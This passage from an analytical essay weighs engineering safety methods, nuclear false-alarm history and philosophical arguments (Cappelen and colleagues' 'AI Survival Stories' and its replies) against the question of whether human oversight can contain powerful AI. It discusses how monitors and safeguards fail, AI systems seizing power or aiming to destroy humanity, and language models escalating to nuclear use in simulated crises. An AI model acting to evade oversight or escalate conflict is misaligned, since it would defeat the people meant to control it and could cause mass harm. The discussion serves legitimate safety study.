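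Byrnes argues that nobody can write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that can do what the most capable people do. He imagines one that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have told Bezos how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. A general system would be valuable because it could work out what to do when its makers could not.

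Achiam's side can answer that makers only need to specify what the system must *not* do. Byrnes thinks this fails too. He argues that a system that follows the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes however long the list is, and that for a system that follows the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. But a long document can still help in the second case, because people who agree about the spirit of a rule often disagree about particular cases, and the document can settle those in advance. It doesn't, however, explain how to build a system that reliably follows it.

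Current practice partly supports Achiam. AI companies write long specifications, and as one reader of Byrnes's essay observed, today's models seem fairly easy to shape that way. Byrnes expects the difficulty to come when systems operate outside the conditions in which they were tested. A car might work 99.99 percent of the time on a warm, dry indoor track and hardly at all in cold rain, and more tests on the track would not help. He thinks the first time AI systems could seize power irreversibly will differ greatly from any safe test.

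Byrnes and Achiam disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Byrnes agrees that deep understanding, careful testing and attention to detail are the minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a new situation. But he thinks nobody knows how to apply them to AGI, and that AI companies have neither the time nor the culture to do it. His conclusion is therefore more demanding than Achiam's, because an engineer would normally refuse to build a system if nobody could meet the ordinary engineering standards it required.

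Leveson's approach partly avoids the problem because engineers can begin with the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, without specifying everything the system should do. For example, they might prevent a coding agent from deleting live data for any reason. The dangerous conditions are much harder to define for a system that runs a company or invents new technology, since its makers may not recognise them.

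### What it would take to show that an AI system is safe

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have long worked on safety-critical systems, explain more precisely where the usual methods fail. Aircraft engineers describe the environment a system will work in, decide what it should do and look for hazards. They then write safety requirements and check that these cover the hazards. Next they specify how the system will work, verify that what they build meets the requirements, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the system is safe to use.

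Specification and verification are difficult for AI in general because nobody knows in detail how a trained model works. For general-purpose models, the earlier steps are difficult too, because their makers don't know what people will use them for. A company that builds a hospital tool from such a model can look for hazards in the hospital but may know very little about the model.

Testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough when the standard is very high. Aircraft engineers may have to show that a critical failure will happen less than once in a billion hours. To be 95 percent confident of that from experience alone, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. A million copies of an AI system could accumulate those hours in about four months. But the result would hold only if the system and its environment stayed the same, and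 a catastrophe during the trial would cause real harm.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest surrounding AI with simpler components that engineers can understand. A "guard" checks whether the system stays within safe limits and intervenes if it doesn't. A nuclear plant's protection system can work this way with only a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow. They also suggest having a second, differently designed system check the first, but warn that engineers can't assume the two will fail independently.

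A safeguard works only if its measurements reliably indicate danger. At Three Mile Island, the operators monitored a water level that normally showed whether the core was covered, but it stopped doing so when steam formed. An AI system that handles payments can be given a spending limit, but nobody knows which few measurements would show that a general-purpose agent was about to do something catastrophic.

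Bloomfield and Rushby reported in 2024 that the company and government safety frameworks they had examined did not mention these methods. Anthropic's recent risk report is closer to what they recommend, since it gives an explicit argument for safety that outsiders can challenge. METR's reviewers found that argument inadequate for ruling out misalignment. The method is meant to produce this kind of criticism, but METR can't stop a company from using a model the way the FAA can ground a plane.

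Near misses could supply some of the missing evidence if people recognise them. Maas fears that with AI people often won't, because it may be unclear what a near accident would look like. Even when everyone agrees that a disaster almost happened, it can be hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or people were lucky. Leveson and colleagues say that Scott Sagan's history of close calls with nuclear weapons supports either reading.

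## What nuclear false alarms show about human judgement as a last safeguard

Nuclear weapons are hard to reconcile with the error-prevention premise. By that premise, a warhead should pose no existential risk because it prevents no errors, yet errors in handling warheads could kill more people than almost any other kind of accident. Whether even a full nuclear war would cause extinction is a separate question. A defender can reply that a warhead is only a tool, and that the premise applies to the whole system of weapons, sensors, computers and people. But that system relies on the judgement of ordinary officers to catch its mistakes.

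The most worrying mistake is inadvertent nuclear war, in which a country launches its weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Missiles from submarines can arrive sooner, so officers have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

### A training tape and a faulty chip

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a large Soviet attack. Test data had got into the live warning system by mistake, according to GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had loaded a training tape that simulated such an attack. Investigators never managed to reproduce the failure that sent the tape's contents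 to the main command centres, according to the same organisation's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*

A real attack would have left half an hour at most to respond. Officers were sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, and radar sites reported detecting nothing. Satellites showed no launches either, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, so commanders cancelled the alert.

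Other barriers remained in the American system, which had three levels of emergency conference. Duty officers held the lowest several times a day, the middle one brought in senior commanders, and the highest brought in the president. The 1979 alarm reached the middle level. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), found that nobody had ever convened the highest.

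In a well-known story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, wakes to a report of a Soviet attack and learns that it is false just before he calls the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to November 1979, while *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) links it to the next serious alarm, in June 1980.

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a safeguard, a message that NORAD continuously sent to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 47-cent chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending, so they couldn't see the error.

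At about 2:25 a.m., a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that its sensors had detected nothing, and the screen cleared, but a few minutes later it showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Then a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles from submarines.

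According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers fit no pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Even so, a Pentagon officer called a middle-level conference at 2:49, apparently to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after 33 minutes, by which time real missiles would probably have landed.

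NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings came back. Bomber crews started their engines again, although everyone knew the system had just produced a false alarm. NORAD formally declared within about four minutes that there was no attack, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. The Air Force later told him to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data before alerting the crews under most conditions.

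The bomber crews' orders could be reversed, and senior officers and civilians would have had to make many more decisions before the bombers were sent to attack. The main weakness was that people took too long to act on what they already believed.

### Petrov and the commanders above him

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov is popularly remembered as the man who saved the world. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was in charge of a command centre near Moscow that ran the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Soviet protocol was to retaliate, but Petrov decided not to report the alarm to his superiors.

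Petrov correctly judged that the alarm was false. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a study by a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, reports that Petrov had several reasons. A surprise attack seemed unlikely even in that tense autumn, and a real one would have involved far more missiles. The satellite system was new and people still doubted its reliability. The visual picture his crew had from the satellite's sensors also did not confirm a launch.

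Sunlight reflected off high clouds probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost in line at that moment, so the reflections could have gone straight into the sensors. A Soviet investigation reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. Ground radars could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes to decide, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30.

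But Petrov was not the only safeguard. The alarm appears to have gone automatically up the chain of command as far as the General Staff, and his report that it was false followed. Above him were the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and Podvig found no evidence that any of them was ready to treat the alarm as real.

Even if they had believed it, they could not have launched immediately. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the country's leaders sent a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation. Waiting would have meant losing some missiles to a first strike, but it would have given the leaders much better evidence of whether an attack was real.

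Petrov still deserves credit. He told the BBC that "nobody would be able to correct my mistake", and whether or not he was right, he had to decide without knowing what his superiors would do. The reassuring account also rests on limited evidence, because hardly any Soviet documents are available and historians rely mostly on memoirs and interviews.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway toward the North Pole. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site, and a Russian early-warning radar detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators.

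Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with a few missiles would not have been enough to dismiss a single missile this time. According to Russian accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), the rocket's path resembled that of an American submarine missile, and Russian planners had worried that one high-altitude explosion might blind their radars just before a larger attack.

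Officers at the radar station reportedly worked out quickly that the rocket was heading toward Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic, and posed no danger. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a terminal for communicating with military leaders, for the first time. In the most alarming accounts, he had only a few minutes to decide whether to launch. One former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

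Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and cites some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to him a day later. When asked, he rated the danger of the incident 3 out of 10. Even if he is wrong about the briefcase, the preliminary command was still a barrier, and no account suggests that Yeltsin issued it. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* reports that the Russian military said the system had stopped the alarm exactly as it should, although much of the world took the incident as proof of danger.

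### Why officers disbelieved their instruments

The people who dismissed these alarms usually had something to check them against, such as other sensors, a visual picture or the rocket's path. They also distrusted their equipment, which broke down often. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised it as a mistake, and the remaining centre put its unit on alert.

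A more reliable warning system could therefore be harder to overrule. Suppose a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and the system always detects it. If the system gives two serious false alarms a year, about one alarm in 2,000 is real. If engineers reduce false alarms to one a century, about one alarm in 11 is real. Officers would have good reason to take such an alarm more seriously, but it would still probably be false. False alarms would be 200 times rarer, so the improvement would make war more likely if officers became more than 200 times as likely to act on each one.

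Several safeguards also depended on the same belief that an attack was unlikely. Everyone in the chain of command shared this belief, so in a severe crisis they could all lose it together, which would be a common-cause failure. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites an account in which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and intelligence about whether an attack was likely, and any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, when intelligence already pointed toward war, one false sensor reading could have been enough to produce such a warning.

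None of the four alarms occurred during a direct confrontation like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The barriers have also changed since the alarms. Podvig notes that Russian doctrine since 2020 has allowed nuclear use after reliable data on a missile launch, and does not mention waiting for explosions. This may be meant only to keep opponents guessing, but if Russia did stop waiting for explosions, it would remove the barrier that made the 1983 alarm less dangerous than it seems.

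### Sagan's argument about safeguards

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found far more close calls than the official record suggested. He argued that safeguards had caused some of them, because a backup can fail in a way that looks like an attack.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States hurriedly turned a radar in New Jersey toward Cuba for extra warning. On 28 October 1962, its operators reported a missile heading for Florida, but nothing exploded at the predicted time. They had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and the combination confused them.

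In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American warning radar at Thule Air Base in Greenland. The Air Force kept bombers near the base so that, if communications failed, a crew could confirm whether an attack had destroyed it. If the crash had set off a nuclear explosion, it could have looked like the attack the crew was there to detect.

The 1980 alarms fit Sagan's argument well. The bad chip had zeros to change only because a message was being sent to check the lines, and the attempt to find the fault put the bombers on alert a second time. Sagan also thought that organisations learn poorly from such events, because secrecy hides them and people want their own unit to look safe.

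The best counterargument comes from Hart and Goldwater, who insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognised that the machines' information was false and prevented any irrevocable reaction. "In a real sense the total system worked properly", they wrote. No false alarm has ever led to a launch. Officers were able to reject the false numbers on their screens because they had independent sensors, which are safeguards too.

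Both sides can be right about the same event, since one safeguard may cause an alarm and another may stop it. But "the checks held every time" applies only to the last check. In June 1980, some earlier checks failed, and officers followed their procedures for half an hour after they stopped believing the warning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* observes that their checklist might have helped more if it had included an option for not trusting the equipment.

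### What 77 years of survival can prove

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and in the 77 years since, no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war. If the chance of such a war is *p* each year, the chance of 77 years without one is (1 − *p*)⁷⁷.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 4% |
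| 10% | 0.03% |

A standard test rejects any annual risk that would give the observed record less than a 5 percent chance, which rules out risks above about 3.8 percent. This does not mean that the risk is that high, or that there is a 95 percent chance it is lower. The record fits an annual risk of 1 in 1,000 very well, and a risk of 1 in 100 cannot be rejected on this evidence alone. The real risk also rises and falls, so a long calm period may be weak evidence about the next crisis.

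Near misses are more common than wars, but they still provide limited evidence. Hart and Goldwater list four middle-level conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, none of which led to a conference with the president. By the same test, that record is compatible with a chance of up to 53 percent that the next one would have gone further. There were far more minor alarms, but officers dismissed most of them so easily that they provide little evidence of how people would handle a convincing one.

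A near miss is evidence both that faults happen and that something stopped them. How serious it was depends on how many barriers remained and whether the same circumstances could have defeated them all. By that standard, the 1983 alarm was less dangerous than its reputation suggests. The June 1980 alarms are more troubling than one would think from the officers' quick and correct judgement.

### Estimates of inadvertent war

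Barrett and colleagues estimated the risk of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their model multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches a leader and the chance that the leader then launches. It also includes nuclear terrorism that looks like an attack by the other country. Because nobody knows the true values, they gave each number a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times.

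| When leaders might launch | Median annual risk | Mean annual risk | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods or crises | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Only in crises | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the first row, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. The estimates also depend on old false-alarm rates, which come from the United States between 1977 and 1983. The model's most likely value for the chance of a serious crisis is 2 percent a year, based on counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years.

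The least certain numbers in the model are the chances that an alarm reaches a leader and that the leader launches. No false alarm has caused a launch, so Barrett and colleagues worked out which probabilities are consistent with that record. If there have been fewer false alarms, there have also been fewer chances to see people handle them correctly, so the model gives each alarm a higher chance of causing a launch. Halving the assumed rate of false alarms therefore reduces the estimated risk by less than half.

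The model also treats Russian procedures as roughly equivalent to American ones, but according to Podvig's history, the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. It counts 1995 as a case in which a leader considered launching, but Podvig thinks the leader probably did not. Both corrections would lower the estimate for Russia, at least if the country still follows Soviet practice.

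Other estimates are no more precise. Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1 percent a year, aiming only for the right order of magnitude. He considers 10 percent a year almost surely too high. RAND, an American research organisation, found that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

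The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a date. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm, and its median estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers have argued that survival proves even less than these calculations suggest. Nobody would be left to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, so people can only observe histories that humanity survived. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) conclude that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would destroy all observers.

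Survivors will find no human extinction in their past, however likely it was, just as a net with six-inch holes will catch no small fish, however many are in the pond.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the comparison with a fishing net is misleading. The size of the net's holes doesn't depend on whether the pond contains small fish, but whether anyone is alive after 77 years of danger does depend on how great the danger was. Human survival is therefore itself evidence of a lower risk.

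Suppose someone initially considers an annual extinction risk of 1 percent and one of 4 percent equally likely. Humanity has a 46 percent chance of surviving 77 years under the lower risk and a 4 percent chance under the higher one. Learning that humanity survived should lower the person's confidence in the higher risk from 50 percent to about 9 percent. In the strongest version of the anthropic shadow, that confidence would stay at 50 percent.

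Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who would exist whatever happened on Earth and can see Earth's whole history. Thomas argues that this observer and a survivor on Earth should draw the same conclusion from a long record without extinction.

The best objections concern the rules for reasoning about which observer one is. In a forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the paper's title, Lukas Finnveden considered an example with two inhabited planets and two possible levels of risk. Survivors began with 50 percent confidence in the higher risk. One common rule lowered this to 38.5 percent, and another lowered it to about 36 percent. Finnveden concluded that a shadow of any significant size would require an unusual and, in his view, unreasonable rule.

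Thomas's argument seems right, and it means that survival is real evidence, but 77 years is too short a period to make that evidence strong. The dispute also matters less for nuclear war than for events that would certainly kill everyone, because any survivors of a nuclear war would know it had happened.

### AI that advises and AI that launches

Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, said that AI "should not be in the loop" or decide how and when to use a nuclear weapon. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people need to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

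The agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover the information behind that decision. An AI system could analyse satellite data, estimate the chance of an attack and recommend a response without making the decision. These commitments are also political statements, and other countries have no reliable way to verify them.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* warns against expecting much from a human in the loop. In 1980, officers gave great weight to a screen of random numbers produced by a faulty chip, even though they could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack. An AI system's assessment could be harder to dismiss because it might come with a coherent explanation. A call to NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the system had reached its conclusion.

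Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in such crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run countries in simulated conflicts. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models and human experts behaved differently in war games.

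Those models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that frontier models show sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates how models approach escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control. But a model could use sophisticated reasoning to argue for striking first.

Simulations like these are most relevant to how models would advise leaders. If a model tends to favour escalation in a game, its recommendations might push a leader the same way, although models may act differently when they can tell that a crisis is fictional. The false alarms instead required people to doubt the information itself. An experiment that tells a model what has happened can't measure its ability to do this. A better test would give it contradictory data like those of June 1980, with the details changed because models have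 probably read about the real case.

A simulated launch gives some idea of what a model might do with launch authority, but it is not evidence that a government will grant that authority. In the 1980s, though, Soviet officials considered a system, often called the Dead Hand, that would automatically order retaliation after it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the country's leaders. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support, and the Soviet system never operated that way.

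The American figures show how reliable a system with launch authority would have to be. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, or about 98 a year. At that rate, a system that wrongly launched in one of every 10,000 such cases would start a war about once a century. If the same system only gave advice, and people rejected nine out of ten of its wrong recommendations to launch, a war would start about once every thousand years. If they came to trust it and approved whatever it recommended, the rate would return to about once a century.

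## Whether small risks can be held down for long enough

Even a very small annual risk adds up over thousands of years, and seventy-seven years without a nuclear war is a short record compared with how long humanity might hope to last. For these reasons, *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) argues that human oversight is unlikely to protect humanity from powerful AI in the long run.

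They describe four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful systems arrive, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that have such a reason. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people largely free.

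Cappelen and colleagues treat these as layers of protection, with oversight as the last. They therefore judge oversight by assuming the other layers have failed, which means that powerful AI systems exist and some aim to destroy humanity. Overseeing such systems is much harder than catching a coding agent's mistakes.

It also limits what the argument can show. Suppose each of the other three layers has a 50 percent chance of working if the ones before it fail. Humanity then has a 12.5 percent chance of being destroyed if oversight never works, and a 6.25 percent chance if it works half the time.

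### How annual risks add up

If a catastrophe has a chance *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Cappelen and colleagues give no annual figures, so the risks in this table are only illustrative.

| Annual risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 26% |
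| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Starts at 1%, halves every ten years | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| The same, but never below 0.01% | 14% | 21% | 36% |

For a 95 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years, a constant annual risk would have to be below about 1 in 58,000.

In the fourth row, the risk starts at ten times the constant risk in the first row, but because it keeps halving, the total never exceeds about 14 percent over any length of time. About half of that comes in the first ten years. If progress were slower and the risk halved every 50 years, the limit would be about 52 percent.

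Over unlimited time, catastrophe can be certain even if the annual risk keeps falling. If the risk were 1 percent in the first year, half a percent in the second, a third of a percent in the third and so on, catastrophe would eventually be certain, but its cumulative probability would be only about 8 percent after 3,000 years.

The case against oversight must therefore include a reason to think that the annual risk will stop falling or will fall too slowly. In the last row, a minimum risk of 1 in 10,000 a year makes little difference in the first century but more than doubles the total risk over 3,000 years.

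### Fallible safeguards and a near-perfect standard

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk cannot be reduced below a certain level because safeguards depend on fallible people and devices, a problem they call bottlenecking. An overseer may not notice an attack, a shutdown switch may fail, or a programmer may make a mistake in the monitoring code. The experiments on human overseers make the first failure plausible. If hostile systems made ten serious attempts a year and the safeguards missed one in 100,000, the annual risk would be 0.01 percent. The risk would stay at that level if nobody could make the safeguards more reliable.

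The weak point in the argument is its claim that reliability has a ceiling. Nobody has shown where that ceiling is, or that it is too low to hold small risks down for long enough. Commercial aviation also depends on fallible people, but it has become far safer. Engineers can combine safeguards too, although common-cause failures reduce the benefit.

Still, showing that safeguards were good enough would be very hard. To be 95 percent confident from experience alone that the annual risk was below 0.001 percent, people would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe.

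The standard is so high partly because people would have to meet it for so long, and partly because AI keeps improving, so a safeguard that controls one generation of systems may not control the next. Cappelen and colleagues call this the perfection barrier. They add that small risks accumulate as long as they are not perfectly correlated.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment to the risk from an asteroid. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Unless somebody intervened, the real chance was already either 0 or 100 percent, and further measurements showed which. By contrast, a 10 percent estimate of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that have not yet happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think misalignment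 is more like the asteroid, because research might show that the true risk is zero.

When the annual risk is uncertain, compounding its average can overstate the long-run risk. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the annual risk is 0.1 percent and a 50 percent chance that it is zero. The average is 0.05 percent, which would compound to a more than 99 percent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 years. But the true chance can never exceed 50 percent, because catastrophe is impossible if the annual risk is zero.

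The distinction is a good reason not to compound a general estimate of AI risk over a thousand years. But it doesn't answer the argument against oversight, because the existence of hostile systems is already a premise of that argument.

### When safety falls behind

As AI systems become more capable, people could use them to improve oversight by finding flaws, monitoring other systems and designing better safeguards. These improvements might reduce the risk faster than new capabilities increase it.

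Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress will be uneven, a pattern they call equilibrium fluctuation. Even if safety is usually ahead, some new capability will occasionally arrive before anyone can control it. Over a long enough time, these periods without control could make destruction likely.

Suppose the annual risk is normally 0.001 percent but rises to 1 percent in one year out of 50. The cumulative risk is about 19 percent over 1,000 years and 47 percent over 3,000, and nearly all of it comes from the few dangerous years. Good safety in an ordinary year is therefore weak evidence about the long-run risk.

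This is fatal only if the dangerous periods keep coming and remain dangerous. If the first carried a 1 percent risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would be only about 2 percent. The risk might fall because people learn from each episode, or because AI eventually runs out of fundamentally new ways to threaten them. Cappelen and colleagues make a good case that fluctuations will happen but a weaker one that they will go on for thousands of years without getting milder.

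They also doubt that people would leave a safe system alone. Even if powerful AI systems were perfectly safe, researchers would keep making them more powerful, with no guarantee that the new versions would be safe. They also think that if giving up a little control brings a large gain in power, as it may, the temptation could become overwhelming, and that developers have already given in to it by moving beyond systems that had almost no chance of causing serious harm.

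What AI companies do after accidents partly fits this account. OpenAI, for example, resumed training after its two-week pause.

But people do sometimes abandon or avoid a technology. Cappelen and colleagues mention the end of airships after the Hindenburg disaster and the taboo against human cloning, though they point out that no such case has lasted a thousand years. Small annual risks add up for bans just as they do for oversight. A ban with a 0.1 percent chance of collapsing each year has a 63 percent chance of collapsing within 1,000 years.

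### Other philosophers' replies

*AI Survival Stories* drew several published replies, mostly about whether humanity would have to rely on oversight. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Cappelen and colleagues give too little reason to expect AI systems to want humanity's destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. A father may want some power to look after his children without wanting as much as he can get. If AI systems are similar, human overseers don't have to be nearly perfect.

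In their response, Cappelen and colleagues largely accept that conflict need not end in destruction, but they find the comparison with countries only partly reassuring. Countries deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, and people might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that over thousands of years, countries also pose a serious risk of extinction.

That concession makes the argument less specific to AI. Any technology that could destroy humanity has to be controlled for as long as it exists, and advanced AI might reduce some of the other dangers. A complete calculation would therefore compare the total risk with and without powerful AI, and either could turn out to be lower.

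In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that humanity could survive even if it controlled nothing. If there were many superhuman systems with different aims, each might stop the others from taking over. Similarly, no person has destroyed humanity so far because nobody can do it alone and it is hard to organise a large group that wants to.

Cappelen and colleagues agree to add this as a fifth way to survive. They note that aligned systems might bargain with misaligned ones and secure some of the world's resources for humanity. This looks less promising if the systems fight instead, if humanity is easy to destroy even with aligned systems present, or if alignment makes a system weaker.

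Dung also points out that a list of ways to survive is bound to leave some out, so it gives an upper bound on the risk, while a list of ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound for the same reason. He suggests using both. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed many ways to survive.

The bigger problem with their method is that its results depend heavily on guesses. Someone who gives each of the four layers a 90 percent chance of working gets a 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction, while someone who gives each layer a 10 percent chance gets about 66 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor object to all estimates of this kind because there is no useful record of similar events and no precise model to base them on.

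In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh is more worried about dangers that build up. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually held less cash in reserve. The system kept absorbing shocks because a bank in trouble could borrow from another. No failures prompted stricter rules until the system was too fragile. The annual risk from AI could similarly rise for years while every year looked safe. Central banks now run stress tests for this kind of weakness, and Vredenburgh calls for similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI.

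She also explains why caution may come too late. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers avoid policies that are likely enough to cause very serious harm. Suppose a regulator rejects any AI system that adds more than a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. It would approve 1,000 systems that each added 0.01 percent, although their combined risk would be about 9.5 percent. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a real political problem. In their view, an ideal regulator would also consider that each year of development makes further development harder to stop.

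### Harm does not take precision

*AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, uses a dartboard to illustrate another aspect of the perfection barrier. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting a tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times harder again. Getting closer to perfect safety is like aiming at an ever smaller target, whereas a powerful system can do a great deal of harm without aiming at all.

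This counts against the error-prevention premise, which says a system must be able to avoid mistakes before it can be dangerous. On the dartboard view, it is mainly the people trying to stay safe who need that ability. A clumsy system that controls something powerful could be very dangerous because it is clumsy, and giving it more power would increase the damage without making it more careful.

However, this asymmetry does not always hold. A deliberate takeover requires precision, and some safety measures require little, such as leaving a machine unplugged or refusing it access to a bank account. Random damage is easy to cause, but killing everyone may also require precision because people live in so many different places and conditions.

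The dartboard analogy supports the conclusion that an AI can cause a disaster even with little ability to prevent errors, but it doesn't show that the disaster would be existential.

*AI Survival Stories* also considers a future much like the one the premise describes, in which powerful systems try to destroy humanity but happen to fail every time because of their own mistakes. It calls this incredible good luck that would probably run out. Defenders who learn from failed attempts could make it last longer, but then humanity's safety would depend on their alertness as well as on the systems' mistakes.

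### Whether safety measures make failure worse

*AI Safety* draws its main claim from the example of a climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk when she is four feet up. A fall from there might break a few bones, but the chalk would help her reach a height from which a fall could kill her, so giving it to her would be a mistake.

The authors apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
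2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. This argument is offered as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to reject. It is not meant to apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously make them more dangerous over time.

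Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Showing that safety measures make disasters rarer is not enough, since a later disaster may be much larger. Suppose a measure delays the first failure until AI can kill 10 million people instead of 10,000. Counting only that failure, the measure reduces expected deaths only if it brings the chance that the failure ever happens below 1 in 1,000. The authors doubt that safety can improve so much, for the same reasons they doubt oversight. They compare safety and danger to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor, both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, one lapse is enough for disaster, and a later lapse is worse.

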